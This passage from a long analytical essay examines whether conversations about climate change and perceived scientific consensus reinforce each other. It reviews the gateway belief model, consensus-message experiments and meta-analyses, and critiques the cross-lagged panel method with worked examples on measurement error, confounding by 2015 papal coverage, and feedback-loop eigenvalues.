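There are hints that what people say in these conversations matters. In Tupone's study, anxiety was more strongly linked to public action among people who were also optimistic. Orr and colleagues recommend that communicators who raise worrying facts also mention solutions, to prevent distress. In the German panel, people who knew more about climate change were more worried but less anxious, which suggests that people may be able to take the problem seriously without being overwhelmed.

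## Does talk work by teaching people what scientists agree on?

A woman who talks about climate change with her sister might learn how carbon dioxide traps heat, hear about a flood her sister lived through, or just realize that her sister cares. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, writing that without such conversations people may never learn that their friends and family care about the issue. But their 2019 study measured only one thing people might learn from talking, which was how many climate scientists think human-caused warming is happening.

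The choice reflects the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues proposed in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Three of the 2019 study's four authors also worked on that paper. Few people can judge the evidence on climate change for themselves, so in this model people rely on agreement among experts, assuming that something nearly all specialists accept is probably true.

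The model also predicts that a message about the consensus will change a person's estimate of scientific agreement most, her own beliefs and worry less, and her support for action least, because the message that 97% of climate scientists agree contains no information about carbon taxes or wind farms.

Opponents of climate policy had a similar theory. In 2002, the political strategist Frank Luntz warned that people's views would change if they came to think the science was settled. He advised keeping "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate" (quoted in van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019, *The gateway belief model*).

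For the loop to work this way, conversation has to raise people's estimates of scientific agreement, and higher estimates have to change what people believe and make them talk more. Researchers have tested the effect on beliefs far more thoroughly than the effect of conversation on estimates or of estimates on conversation.

### Two panels with different answers

Kerr and Wilson (2018) tested whether perceived agreement among scientists changes people's beliefs outside the laboratory. They surveyed 356 students in New Zealand twice, five months apart. The students' estimates of scientific agreement did not predict their later belief in climate change.

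In their reply, van der Linden and colleagues objected that Kerr and Wilson's participants were psychology undergraduates, 78% of them women, who mostly accepted the science already. The students' average estimate of agreement was 78.0% in the first wave and 78.7% in the second, and their average belief rose only from 5.16 to 5.18. Van der Linden and colleagues questioned whether the answers varied enough for a reliable analysis. They also pointed out that Kerr and Wilson had tested only part of the model, because they had not measured worry or support for action.

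The objection that the averages did not change is weak, because a cross-lagged model compares people with one another. Average belief also barely changed in the American panel that van der Linden and colleagues offered as a better test, rising from 3.24 to 3.27 on a four-point scale. The objection that variation was limited is stronger, because people who start near the top of a scale have little room to differ.

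Sample size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. With 356 people, the standard error of a standardized coefficient is roughly 0.05. If perceived agreement had affected the students' beliefs as strongly as estimated in the American panel (a coefficient of 0.24), Kerr and Wilson would almost certainly have detected it, though they could easily have missed an effect of 0.08.

The American result also leaves some doubt about which belief comes first. The coefficient for belief predicting later perceived agreement, 0.16, was not significantly smaller than the one for perceived agreement predicting later belief (p = 0.06). Perceived agreement predicted later belief among both liberals (0.35) and conservatives (0.18).

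However, this analysis doesn't independently support the 2019 study, because both used the same 1,263 people and the same two waves from 2015. Anything unusual about that panel or year would affect both. The panel evidence therefore comes from only two samples: perceived agreement predicted later belief in the American one but not in the New Zealand one. Van der Linden and colleagues themselves considered experiments much stronger evidence than either.

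### What one sentence can change

In the 2015 experiment, van der Linden and colleagues studied 1,104 Americans. They showed some a message about the scientific consensus, in forms that included plain text, a pie chart and metaphors, and compared them with a control group. The messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points.

The effects later in the chain were much smaller. Each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with increases of 0.12 points in belief that climate change is happening and 0.15 points in belief that people cause it, both on 100-point scales. Multiplying the published coefficients along the chain gives gains of about 1.5 points in belief that climate change is happening, 1.9 points in belief that people cause it, and only half a point in support for action.

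The 2019 replication was almost six times as large, with 6,301 Americans. As in the original experiment, van der Linden and colleagues tried to hide its purpose by mixing their questions about global warming with others, this time about drunk-driving laws and the Apple Watch. They told the message group that each person would see a statement picked at random from a large database, but everyone in the group saw the same one: "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening". The control group sorted words instead. After some questions about a new Star Wars film, both groups answered the global warming questions again.

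The table shows how much the answers changed. The last column, recalculated from the published averages, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of people's answers.

| Outcome | Change with message | Change in control group | Published effect size (*d*) | Difference in standard deviations of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement (0 to 100%) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
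| Belief that warming is happening (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Belief that people cause it (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action (1 to 7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The published effect sizes are larger because van der Linden and colleagues appear to have divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the answers themselves because most people don't change their answers much in a few minutes. Both methods are legitimate, but the last column better shows how far the message moved people relative to how much they differ from one another.

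People in the control group read nothing about climate scientists, but their worry still rose by 0.18 of a point, nearly two thirds of the rise in the message group. Perhaps answering questions about global warming is enough to make people slightly more worried about it. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have made the message look almost three times as effective at raising worry as it was.

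The large effect on perceived agreement also calls for some caution, because someone who reads "97%" and is asked for the percentage a few minutes later can repeat it even if she doesn't believe it or won't remember it next month. The effects on personal belief are harder to explain this way, because the message did not tell people how to answer those questions. These effects are small, but in an experiment of this size they are unlikely to be due to chance.

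It is less certain that the message changed beliefs by raising people's estimates of scientific agreement. The researchers randomly assigned the message, but they could not assign how much each person's estimate would rise. They inferred this step because people whose estimates rose more also tended to change their beliefs more. The inference is reasonable for a message that mentions only scientific agreement, but some people may be more inclined than others to revise all their answers after reading something, which would produce the same pattern.

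These results also provide a check on the second half of the 2019 panel model. In that model, one standard deviation more talk raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by about 1.9 points, which in turn raised worry by 0.018 of a standard deviation. In the experiment, a 16-point gain in perceived agreement raised worry by 0.05 of a standard deviation. At that rate, 1.9 points would raise worry by about 0.006, a third of the panel's figure. For the belief that people cause warming, the same calculation gives about 0.015, compared with 0.025 in the panel.

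One explanation is that the panel overstates the effect of perceived agreement, because it compares answers from the same autumn questionnaire. Another is that the experiment understates the effect, because people need months to adjust their other beliefs after learning what scientists think. Either way, the experiment gives no reason to think the loop is stronger than the 2019 study suggested.

### Belief moves more easily than policy support

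*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) is the largest collection of relevant experiments, with 396 effect sizes from 76 experiments and 76,033 participants. Only some of this evidence is about consensus messages. The totals also include tests of appeals to religion, morality and national security, and of messages meant to make people doubt climate change.

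Consensus messages appeared in 20 of the samples and moved climate attitudes by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), so the average person who saw one would hold stronger views than about 54% of the control group, instead of 50%. Other attempts to persuade people did about as well, averaging 0.08 standard deviations when the researchers excluded messages that promoted doubt.

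Across all these attempts at persuasion, the effect was 0.12 for the belief that climate change is happening, 0.10 for the belief that people cause it, 0.08 for concern or worry, and 0.01 for policy support. The policy figure isn't specific to consensus messages, but it fits the small gains in support for action in the 2015 and 2019 experiments. People can accept that a problem is real without wanting to pay for the solution, and some of the messages may have aimed only to change beliefs.

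In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) reexamined the same 20 samples to see whether consensus messages backfire among conservatives, who in some studies had reacted to them with anger or counterarguments. The average effect was 0.06 for conservatives, 0.08 for moderates and 0.11 for liberals. The difference between liberals and conservatives was not significant, although 20 samples are too few to rule out a modest one. Conservatives may resist the message, but the study found no sign that it pushed their beliefs in the opposite direction.

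In the 2019 replication, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did. They had more room to do so because their average estimate started at 62%, compared with 76% for liberals. But the message did not have a reliably larger effect on conservatives' own beliefs about warming than on liberals'. It is easier to learn what scientists think than to come to agree with them, especially for people whose friends and political party disagree with the scientists.

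The pattern is similar outside the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) used 10,527 online volunteers. A standard message about the consensus substantially reduced misperceptions of scientific agreement (*d* = 0.47) and slightly raised belief and worry, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis did not make the message more effective. Both versions had more effect on people who trusted climate scientists less and on those with right-leaning views.

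The effect on belief may also depend on the subject. Newswise's press release *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change* describes experiments by van Stekelenburg, a communication scientist at Radboud University, and colleagues. They explained what a scientific consensus is, then told people what most scientists think. This corrected mistaken beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food, but was less effective for beliefs about humanity's impact on the climate. Perhaps people had already heard the climate message, or had stronger reasons to resist it.

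### Does ordinary conversation convey the consensus?

Reading a clear statement on a screen is not much like talking with a friend, who may mention scientists only in passing or not at all. *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer comparison. Some of the 1,048 American participants read an article about climate change making beer more expensive. One version included two sentences about the scientific consensus in its second-to-last paragraph.

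Those two sentences raised perceived agreement about as much as a statement shown on its own, but neither the article nor the statement changed people's other attitudes to climate change. In an earlier pilot with 472 students, an article mentioning the consensus had also raised belief and perceived risk, but the larger study did not confirm this.

This suggests that a remark in the middle of a conversation about something else could teach people about the consensus, but might do no more than that. The comparison still makes conversation look better than it should, because Rode and colleagues kept readers on the page for at least a minute and gave them accurate information.

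Friends often don't know how widely scientists agree. In March 2015 about a third of the panel gave no estimate of scientific agreement, and the rest put it at 64% on average, so a typical friend who passed on her own impression would understate the consensus. People who bring up climate change are probably better informed than average, and some may look up the facts first. But a listener who already thought that 80% of scientists agree could come away from many ordinary conversations with a lower estimate.

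The small effect in the 2019 study is another reason for doubt. A one-step increase in talk predicted an estimate only about 2.2 points higher, while reading one sentence raised estimates by 16 points in the 2019 experiment. If friends routinely told one another that nearly all climate scientists agree, we might expect talk to have a larger effect.

The experiment measured its effect within minutes, while the panel measured it after seven months, by which time people may have forgotten what they had heard. The panel model also holds the March estimate constant, so it leaves out anything that frequent talkers had already learned from conversations before then. The small coefficient could mean that few conversations convey the consensus, or that most talkers had learned about it years earlier.

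Conversation can also spread doubt. In Rode and colleagues' meta-analysis, messages designed to weaken belief in climate change moved attitudes by 0.29 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of messages designed to strengthen it. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments in which people saw misinformation that included a fake petition, supposedly from thousands of scientists who rejected human-caused climate change.

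In the larger study, with 755 people, the misinformation lowered perceived agreement, belief in human causation, worry and support for action. In the smaller study, with 207 people, perceived agreement clearly dropped, but the effects on other beliefs were weaker and less consistent. Someone who mentions such a petition at dinner might change their family's estimates of scientific agreement more than someone who says vaguely that scientists are worried. The 2015 panel survey recorded only how often people said they talked, so it did not distinguish between these two kinds of conversation.

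The average relationship in that survey was still positive, which suggests that, if it was causal, conversations raised estimates more than they lowered them. But telling people to talk more would not guarantee the same result. A campaign that relies on this mechanism would have to give people accurate information to share.

### Does knowing about the consensus make people talk?

The loop also depends on people talking more after they learn about scientific agreement, and the evidence for this is much thinner. Goldberg and colleagues found that perceived agreement predicted later talk, with a coefficient of 0.10, but none of the experimental results above shows whether learning about the consensus makes people talk. The 2015 and 2019 experiments measured beliefs, worry and support for action, but not conversation, and Rode and colleagues deliberately left studies of behaviour out of their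 meta-analysis.

Common sense doesn't settle the question either. Knowing that scientists agree could make people more confident about raising the subject, as Goldberg has suggested. Even within the same family, it could also make the subject seem settled, and people rarely discuss something that nobody disputes.

In the closest experiment, Geiger and Swim made concerned people more willing to discuss climate change by correcting a misperception about the people they might talk to. Anyone worried about looking foolish cares how those people will react, and the views of climate scientists are a weaker guide to that.

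In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could randomly assign a consensus message, wait a few months, and ask people how often they had discussed global warming. The main difficulty is that the expected effect is tiny. If the panel's coefficient is causal, and if people kept the full 16-point gain from the 2019 experiment, their talk would rise by about 0.07 of a standard deviation, which is equivalent to about six people in a hundred moving up one step on the four-point scale.

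A simple comparison would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, or somewhat fewer if the researchers also measured how much people talked beforehand. If people forgot half of what they had learned, the comparison would need about four times as many. The 2019 replication had just over 3,150 people in each group, which would have been almost enough under the optimistic assumption. But its final questions came minutes after the message, before anyone had a chance to talk.

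## Can two survey waves show that talk causes concern?

Without such an experiment, the case that talk and perceived scientific agreement raise each other depends on the 2019 panel study by Goldberg and colleagues. They called their two cross-lagged effects evidence of "reciprocal causality", but that interpretation is justified only under certain conditions.

The hardest condition to meet is that the model must include every common cause of talk and perceived agreement. *Unmasking artifactual links*, a reanalysis of research on self-esteem and social relationships, notes that people often overlook this assumption, and that regression also assumes measurement without error. The gap between the waves must also suit how quickly the effect appears and fades. If a conversation changes someone's mind within days and she forgets it within a month, a survey seven months later will miss the effect.

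No survey meets these conditions perfectly, and a strong effect can be too large for some bias to explain. But the 2019 effects were only 0.080 and 0.100, so even a small bias could account for them.

### Lasting differences between people

Suppose Dana follows politics closely, and year after year she talks about global warming more than most people do and gives a higher estimate of scientific agreement. The standard model holds her March estimate constant when it predicts her autumn one, but this only partly accounts for her usual level, because a single answer measures that level imperfectly. How much she talks is further evidence of her usual level, so it will help predict her autumn estimate even if talking has no effect on that estimate.

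Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that when a variable is partly a lasting trait, the autoregressive effects do not fully account for the trait, so the cross-lagged effects partly reflect it. Researchers can then be wrong about whether one variable affects another, which variable has the stronger effect, and whether the effect is positive or negative.

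Hamaker and colleagues proposed a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which splits each answer into three parts. For talk, and in the same way for perceived agreement:

- talk at a wave = everyone's average at that wave + the person's usual distance from the average + her departure from her own usual level at that wave

The middle part is the random intercept. The model applies the cross-lagged equations only to the last part, so its coefficients instead indicate whether Dana later gives a higher estimate than usual when she talks more than usual. This is closer to what a campaigner wants to know, because a campaign asks people to talk more than they do now.

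The two questions can have opposite answers. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, gives the example of exercise, which lowers most people's risk of a heart attack, though an intense bout can cause one. He also applied both models to six waves of data on 4,671 Minnesota adolescents, relating how much smoking they thought they saw in films to how much they smoked. The cross-lagged effects from the two models differed in size, statistical significance and sign.

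Goldberg and colleagues could not have used the random-intercept model, because it needs at least three waves. The reason is a matter of counting. Two variables at two waves make four sets of answers, which have four variances and six covariances (a covariance measures how far two sets of answers vary together). The standard model already has ten unknowns to estimate from those ten numbers:

- two variances and a covariance for the March answers
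- four coefficients, *a* to *d*
- two variances and a covariance for the autumn errors

The random intercepts add three more unknowns: how much people's usual levels of talk vary, how much their usual estimates of agreement vary, and how closely the two go together. That makes thirteen unknowns, too many for ten numbers to determine. A third wave gives 21 numbers for 20 unknowns, which is just enough.

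Even so, two-wave studies are common. Usami and two colleagues reviewed 270 studies of how variables affect each other over time, and 39% had only two waves.

How much this matters for talk depends on how consistently some people talk more than others. In Usami's analysis of Tokyo teenagers, lasting differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variance in depressive symptoms at age 10 and three quarters of the variance in body mass index. In the German panel, they accounted for 87% of the variance in climate worry. How often someone talks about global warming probably varies more from season to season than climate worry does, but lasting differences are unlikely to be negligible.

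### Critics and defenders of the standard model

Some methodologists think researchers should almost never use the standard model. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, simulated data under assumptions he considered realistic and found that the model was very likely to indicate effects that did not exist. It could also underestimate real effects, so the 2019 figures are not necessarily an upper limit.

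*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test on randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, limited to pairs with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. The standard model gave significant "causal" effects in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Some of these pairs may have been cause and effect, and a panel of 1,263 people would produce fewer significant results than a larger one. Still, if the model gives significant effects for almost any two correlated variables, such effects between talk and perceived agreement are weak evidence of a loop.

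*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, defends the standard model. It argues that researchers can deal with common causes either by measuring the likely ones, such as education or political views, and adjusting for them, or by using random intercepts to capture lasting influences they have not measured. According to the reply, adjustment is reasonable in many studies, and it is premature to recommend random intercepts for all of them. This does not help the 2019 study much, because Goldberg and colleagues report no such adjustments.

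Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, says the defenders also argue that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people. This argument has some force here. If years of family conversation taught Dana what scientists think, her lasting differences from other people are partly a result of the loop. A model that sets those differences aside would then remove much of the real effect along with the bias. But researchers would need to follow people for years to see that effect, and two waves seven months apart would still not show where Dana's high estimate came from.

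A third wave would not solve everything either. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, discuss a simulation in which apparent lasting traits arose only because the model left out influences that changed over time. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, found that the newer model can also give false effects when both variables depend on shared conditions that persist for a while and then change. In their analyses of data on 1,856 Dutch teenagers, self-esteem and eating problems appeared to increase each other, decrease each other, or have no effect on each other, depending on the analysis. A few months of heavy news coverage of climate change could be such a condition.

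### How unreliable answers can create a loop

Someone who thinks "most" climate scientists agree might say 70% in March and 80% in the autumn without having changed her mind. She might also describe the same number of conversations as "rarely" the first time and "occasionally" the second. The reliability of a question is the share of the variance in its answers that reflects real differences between people, and the rest of the variance is error.

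Unreliable answers alone can make it look as if there is a feedback loop when there isn't one. Suppose that each person's true level of talk and true estimate of scientific agreement never change. The two correlate at *r* = 0.35, perhaps because people who follow the news are higher on both, but neither affects the other. Each question has a reliability of *ρ* = 0.7, and the errors are random.

Only the true part of an answer carries over from March to the autumn, so answers to the same question at the two waves correlate at *ρ*, or 0.7. Errors in the answers to both questions also lower the correlation between talk and agreement from *r* to *rρ*, or 0.245, whether the two answers come from the same wave or from different ones.

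As before, *T* is talk, *A* is perceived agreement, and 1 and 2 are the waves. When all the variables are in standard deviations, the cross-lagged effect of talk on agreement is:

- *b* = [corr(*T*₁, *A*₂) − corr(*T*₁, *A*₁) × corr(*A*₁, *A*₂)] / [1 − corr(*T*₁, *A*₁)²]

Putting in the three correlations gives:

- *b* = (*rρ* − *rρ* × *ρ*) / (1 − *r*²*ρ*²)
- *b* = *rρ*(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *r*²*ρ*²)
- *b* = 0.245 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.060) = 0.078

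The same formula gives the estimated effect of agreement on later talk, so it is also 0.078. The standard model would therefore show a loop in a population where nobody changes and talk does nothing, and each effect in that loop would be nearly as large as the published effect of talk, 0.080.

The false effect comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. Suppose two people both say 60% in March, one who often talks about global warming and one who never does. Talkers tend to give higher estimates, so 60% is more likely to be a low answer for her and a high one for him. In the autumn, her estimate tends to rise and his to fall as each returns to normal, which makes it look as if her conversations caused the difference.

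The table gives the false effect for other values of *r* and *ρ*.

| Reliability of both questions | True correlation 0.20 | True correlation 0.35 | True correlation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.056 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.095 |
| 0.7 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.132 |

The model can reproduce both published effects at once if the two questions differ in reliability. With a reliability of 0.7 for perceived agreement and 0.625 for talk, and a true correlation of 0.38, it gives 0.080 for the effect of talk on agreement and 0.100 for the effect of agreement on talk.

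This shows only what could have happened, because the correlations and reliabilities are assumptions. If the answers were more reliable than assumed, error would explain less of the published effects. Better questions would not remove the problem entirely, because real but temporary changes have the same effect as errors. If Dana talked less in March only because she was busy at work, that would affect the estimates in the same way as if she had ticked the wrong box.

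In another demonstration, Sorjonen and Melin (2025, *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*) simulated 10,000 people in whom general negativity raised both perfectionism and depression, but neither affected the other. Perfectionism still predicted later depression, with a coefficient of 0.177. The coefficient fell to zero when they also held constant the error in each person's first depression score.

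They then reexamined a meta-analysis of 67 studies, which had concluded that perfectionism and depression reinforce each other in some perfectionists. They ran the model backwards, using later scores to help predict earlier ones. If perfectionism makes people more depressed, then among people who end up equally depressed, the perfectionists should have started out less depressed. Instead, they had started out more depressed. The backward coefficient was positive, at 0.25, as was the ordinary one, at 0.12, which suggests that the supposed effect may be an artefact. The results for the effect of depression on perfectionism were less clear.

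Goldberg and colleagues could apply this check to their panel, because it needs only two waves, but it would not be decisive. If talk and perceived agreement have been reinforcing each other for years, the effect may now only maintain the differences between people, and the backward coefficient could be positive even though the loop is real. In the example with no causal effects, the backward coefficient is 0.078, the same as the forward one.

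### What a seven-month gap measures

Even when a cross-lagged effect is real, its size depends on the time between waves, as Usami notes. Suppose that talk adds 0.015 standard deviations to perceived agreement each month and that both variables keep 95% of their level from one month to the next. The cross-lagged effect after *k* months is then *k* × 0.95^(*k*−1) × 0.015. It is 0.015 after one month, 0.08 after seven and 0.11 after two years, but only about 0.04 after five years, because by then the influence of how much people talked in March has mostly faded.

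So 0.080 applies to one seven-month interval and is not a fixed measure of the loop's strength. Goldberg and colleagues do not explain why that interval would suit the process. The dates suit the panel's original study, which was about the Pope, better. A gap of months also leaves time for other events to change people's minds, and a large one occurred in 2015.

### Pope Francis between the waves

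In June 2015, between the two waves, Pope Francis issued *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter to the Church) that called for action on climate change. He spoke about climate change during a visit to the United States in September. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication dates the second wave to early October, while van der Linden and colleagues date it to September. Either way, it followed months of coverage.

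The table shows the "Francis Effect" report's before-and-after figures, as reported by Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* and Commonweal. The figures cover the 905 people who answered both surveys, 222 of whom were Catholic.

| Answer | All, spring | All, autumn | Catholics, spring | Catholics, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 62% | 66% | 64% | 74% |
| Certain that it is happening | 34% | 40% | 31% | 44% |

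According to Quartz, worry also rose by 8 points among all Americans and 11 among Catholics. Commonweal reports that the share of Catholics who blamed human activity fell by just one point, to 56%.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the Pope. Seventeen percent of the panel said his position had influenced their views, and about half of them said it had made them more concerned, according to Climate Access. But only one in twenty Americans said they had changed their opinion on global warming over the past year. Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* points out that scientists, activists and politicians were also raising the alarm that year. Who deserves the credit does not matter for the loop, because either way something outside people's own conversations was changing their answers.

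A separate survey suggests the same. Leiserowitz and colleagues questioned 1,330 adults that October, and 35% said they discussed global warming at least occasionally, up from 26% in the spring. These were different people from the panel, so the rise cannot be a side effect of answering the same questions twice. In effect, at least 9% of Americans had moved up a step on the talk scale. The 2019 model predicts the same amount of extra talk for someone whose estimate of scientific agreement is 23 points higher.

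News that affected everybody equally would not have biased the cross-lagged effects, because the model compares people with one another. But this news did not reach everybody. NORC's *New Survey On Americans' Views On Papal Encyclical On Climate Change* (2015) reported in August that fewer than one in three Americans knew of the Pope's efforts to publicize global warming. People who already talked about the subject were presumably more likely to notice them.

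Some invented but plausible numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that by October the coverage had reached 20% of the people who never talked about global warming in March, 40% of those who rarely did and 60% of the rest, or about 38% of the panel overall. If the coverage caused the whole 2.7-point rise in the panel's average estimate of scientific agreement, it must have raised the estimates of those it reached by about 7 points on average. Each step up the talk scale adds 20 percentage points to the chance of seeing the coverage, so each step would add about 1.4 points to the average rise. The published effect is about 2.2 points per step, so news alone would account for nearly two thirds of it.

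The same coverage could produce the other half of the loop. People who gave high estimates of scientific agreement in March may have been more interested in what the Pope said, or more inclined to trust it, and so talked about it more afterwards. Their estimates would then predict more talk in the autumn, even though the news had prompted the conversations.

*Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence of such uneven effects, apparently from the same panel. Among people already concerned about climate change, those who had heard more of the Pope's message became more willing to join a campaign and more likely to reward companies for their climate record. The message made no such difference among less concerned people. Myers and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, gender, race, political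 ideology and religion. If the panel was the same, Goldberg and colleagues could have made those adjustments too, and tested whether exposure to the Pope's message explained their result.

Van der Linden and colleagues' 2018 analysis of perceived agreement and belief also hints at a shared influence. Their model appears to assume that the March answers explain any link between the two autumn answers. The data contradicted the model's one testable assumption (chi-squared 17.85 with one degree of freedom, *p* < 0.001), although van der Linden and colleagues called the fit acceptable. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) treats leftover correlation of this kind as a sign that an unmeasured, changing factor affects both variables, which undermines a causal reading of the cross-lagged effects. News coverage could be such a factor. But the correlation could also arise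 because perceived agreement and belief affected each other between the waves, or because people tried to make their autumn answers consistent with each other.

### Dropout and self-reported talk

The 28% dropout rate is probably a smaller problem. On the one question where the figures allow a comparison, the people who dropped out answered much like everyone else. In March, 63% of the whole panel thought global warming was happening, compared with 62% of those who later returned.

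They could still have changed differently afterwards. For example, frequent talkers who lost interest in the subject might have skipped the second survey, which would make talk look more effective than it was. But the pattern would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. If 0.080 is right for the people who stayed, the effect among those who left would need to be about −0.2 to bring the average to zero. If talk had no effect on them, the average would still be about 0.06.

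The problem of self-reporting is harder to dismiss. Respondents estimated how often they talked about global warming, and "occasionally" can mean once a week to one person and twice a year to another. Someone who has come to see global warming as important may also remember more of her conversations about it. Myers and colleagues warned that some people may "simply self-report higher across all survey measures". Like Dana's interest in politics, that habit would be a lasting difference between people and would produce a false loop.

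Van der Linden and colleagues' "common method factor" could be a habit of this kind, or it could last only as long as one questionnaire. If people in a serious mood give higher answers to every climate question that day, talk and agreement will correlate more strongly within a wave than between waves, which makes the cross-lagged effect smaller. In the example above, if shared errors added 0.05 to the correlation between talk and agreement within each wave, the false effect would fall from 0.078 to 0.042. So a common method factor is a reason to distrust the 2019 coefficients, but not necessarily to think they are too high.

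### "Reciprocal causality"

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, three of the four people who wrote the 2019 paper, had been more cautious in the 2018 letter nine months earlier. They accepted that researchers can use cross-lagged analysis to assess causes, but wrote that experiments "provide much stronger evidence for the direction of causality" because random assignment ensures that the message changes the belief and not the reverse. They also encouraged researchers to use experiments, including field experiments.

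They were criticizing Kerr and Wilson's cross-lagged analysis, which had found no effect. The 2019 paper used the same method to support a positive finding. Goldberg, its first author, had not signed the letter, and a two-page report leaves little room for caveats. Still, the abstract uses the phrase "reciprocal causality", and the discussion does not mention that experiments would be stronger evidence. The paper cites the letter only to support its method and the link between perceived agreement and people's beliefs.

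The best defence of the 2019 study is that it improved on earlier research by surveying a national probability sample rather than students and controlling for participants' earlier answers. The proposed mechanism is also plausible. Friends and family are among the sources of climate information that people trust most, and most Americans had something to learn because they underestimated the scientific consensus.

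A national sample is a good reason to think the coefficients describe American adults, but the biases described in this section would affect it as much as any other sample. Holding earlier answers constant reduces those biases but doesn't remove them. In the measurement-error example, it cuts a misleading correlation of 0.245 by about two thirds, to a coefficient of 0.078, which is still as large as the published effect.

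The plausible mechanism is stronger evidence, though people could also have learned about the consensus from the news. A coefficient near zero would have counted against the loop, especially since most of these biases push the coefficients up. The positive result therefore slightly supports a causal loop, but someone who already doubted that conversation changes what people think about scientists would have little reason to change her mind.

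## Would such a loop grow by itself?

Two survey waves can't show that the 2019 effects are causal. Even if they are, talk about climate change would grow by itself only if each increase in talk led, through greater concern, to enough further talk to offset people's drift back to their old habits.

On the published figures, extra talk leads to very little further talk. By Goldberg and colleagues' coefficients, one extra standard deviation of talk raises perceived agreement by 0.080 standard deviations at the next wave, which in turn raises talk by 0.080 × 0.100, or 0.008 standard deviations, at the wave after. If a campaign moved 1,000 people up one step on the four-point scale, say from "rarely" to "occasionally", the first cycle of the loop would take fourteen months and add as much talk as moving another eight people up a step.

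### How a push fades

Some of the original push also lasts. Suppose the autoregressive effect is 0.6 for both variables, so that 60% of any increase survives from one wave to the next. This figure is an assumption. Leaving out the error terms, the equations are then:

- talk at the next wave = 0.6 × talk now + 0.100 × agreement now
- agreement at the next wave = 0.6 × agreement now + 0.080 × talk now

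The table follows a single push of one standard deviation of talk, with and without the loop.

| Months after the push | Extra talk without the loop | Extra talk with the loop | Extra perceived agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| 14 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.096 |
| 21 | 0.216 | 0.230 | 0.087 |
| 28 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.071 |
| 35 | 0.078 | 0.095 | 0.054 |

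After three years, more than 90% of the extra talk has gone, with or without the loop. The extra talk at all waves, including those after the table ends, adds up to 2.50 without the loop and 2.63 with it, so the loop adds about 5%. It would also add about 5% to the effect of a campaign that never stops. If the campaign added 0.1 standard deviations of talk at every wave, talk would level off 0.263 standard deviations above its starting point with the loop, compared with 0.250 without it.

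A push grows or fades depending on the eigenvalues of the two equations, which are the factors by which particular mixtures of the two variables grow or shrink at each wave. Here they are 0.6 ± √0.008, or 0.69 and 0.51. Both are below 1, so every push fades. The loop only slows the fading. In the long run, the extra talk shrinks by 31% per wave, compared with 40% without the loop.

### What runaway growth would take

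Talk would grow by itself only if the larger eigenvalue exceeded 1. If both variables keep 60% of their level, the product of the two cross-lagged effects would have to exceed 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, which is twenty times the estimate of 0.008. Two effects just above 0.4 would be enough, but each would be more than three times what Orth and colleagues call a large effect.

Sampling error can't make up the difference. If both effects were at the top of their 95% confidence intervals, the product would be 0.020 and the loop would add about 15% to the total effect of a push. At the bottom of both intervals, it would add less than 1%.

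Talk could also feed back through worry or through what people think their friends expect of them, and these routes would add to the one in the 2019 study. But if each were as strong as that one, it would take twenty such routes to reach the threshold.

The assumption about persistence matters more, as the next table shows.

| Share surviving to the next wave | Larger eigenvalue | Extra talk added by the loop | Product needed for growth, relative to the estimate |
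|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 3% | 31 times |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 5% | 20 times |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 10% | 11 times |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 25% | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 400% | 1.25 times |

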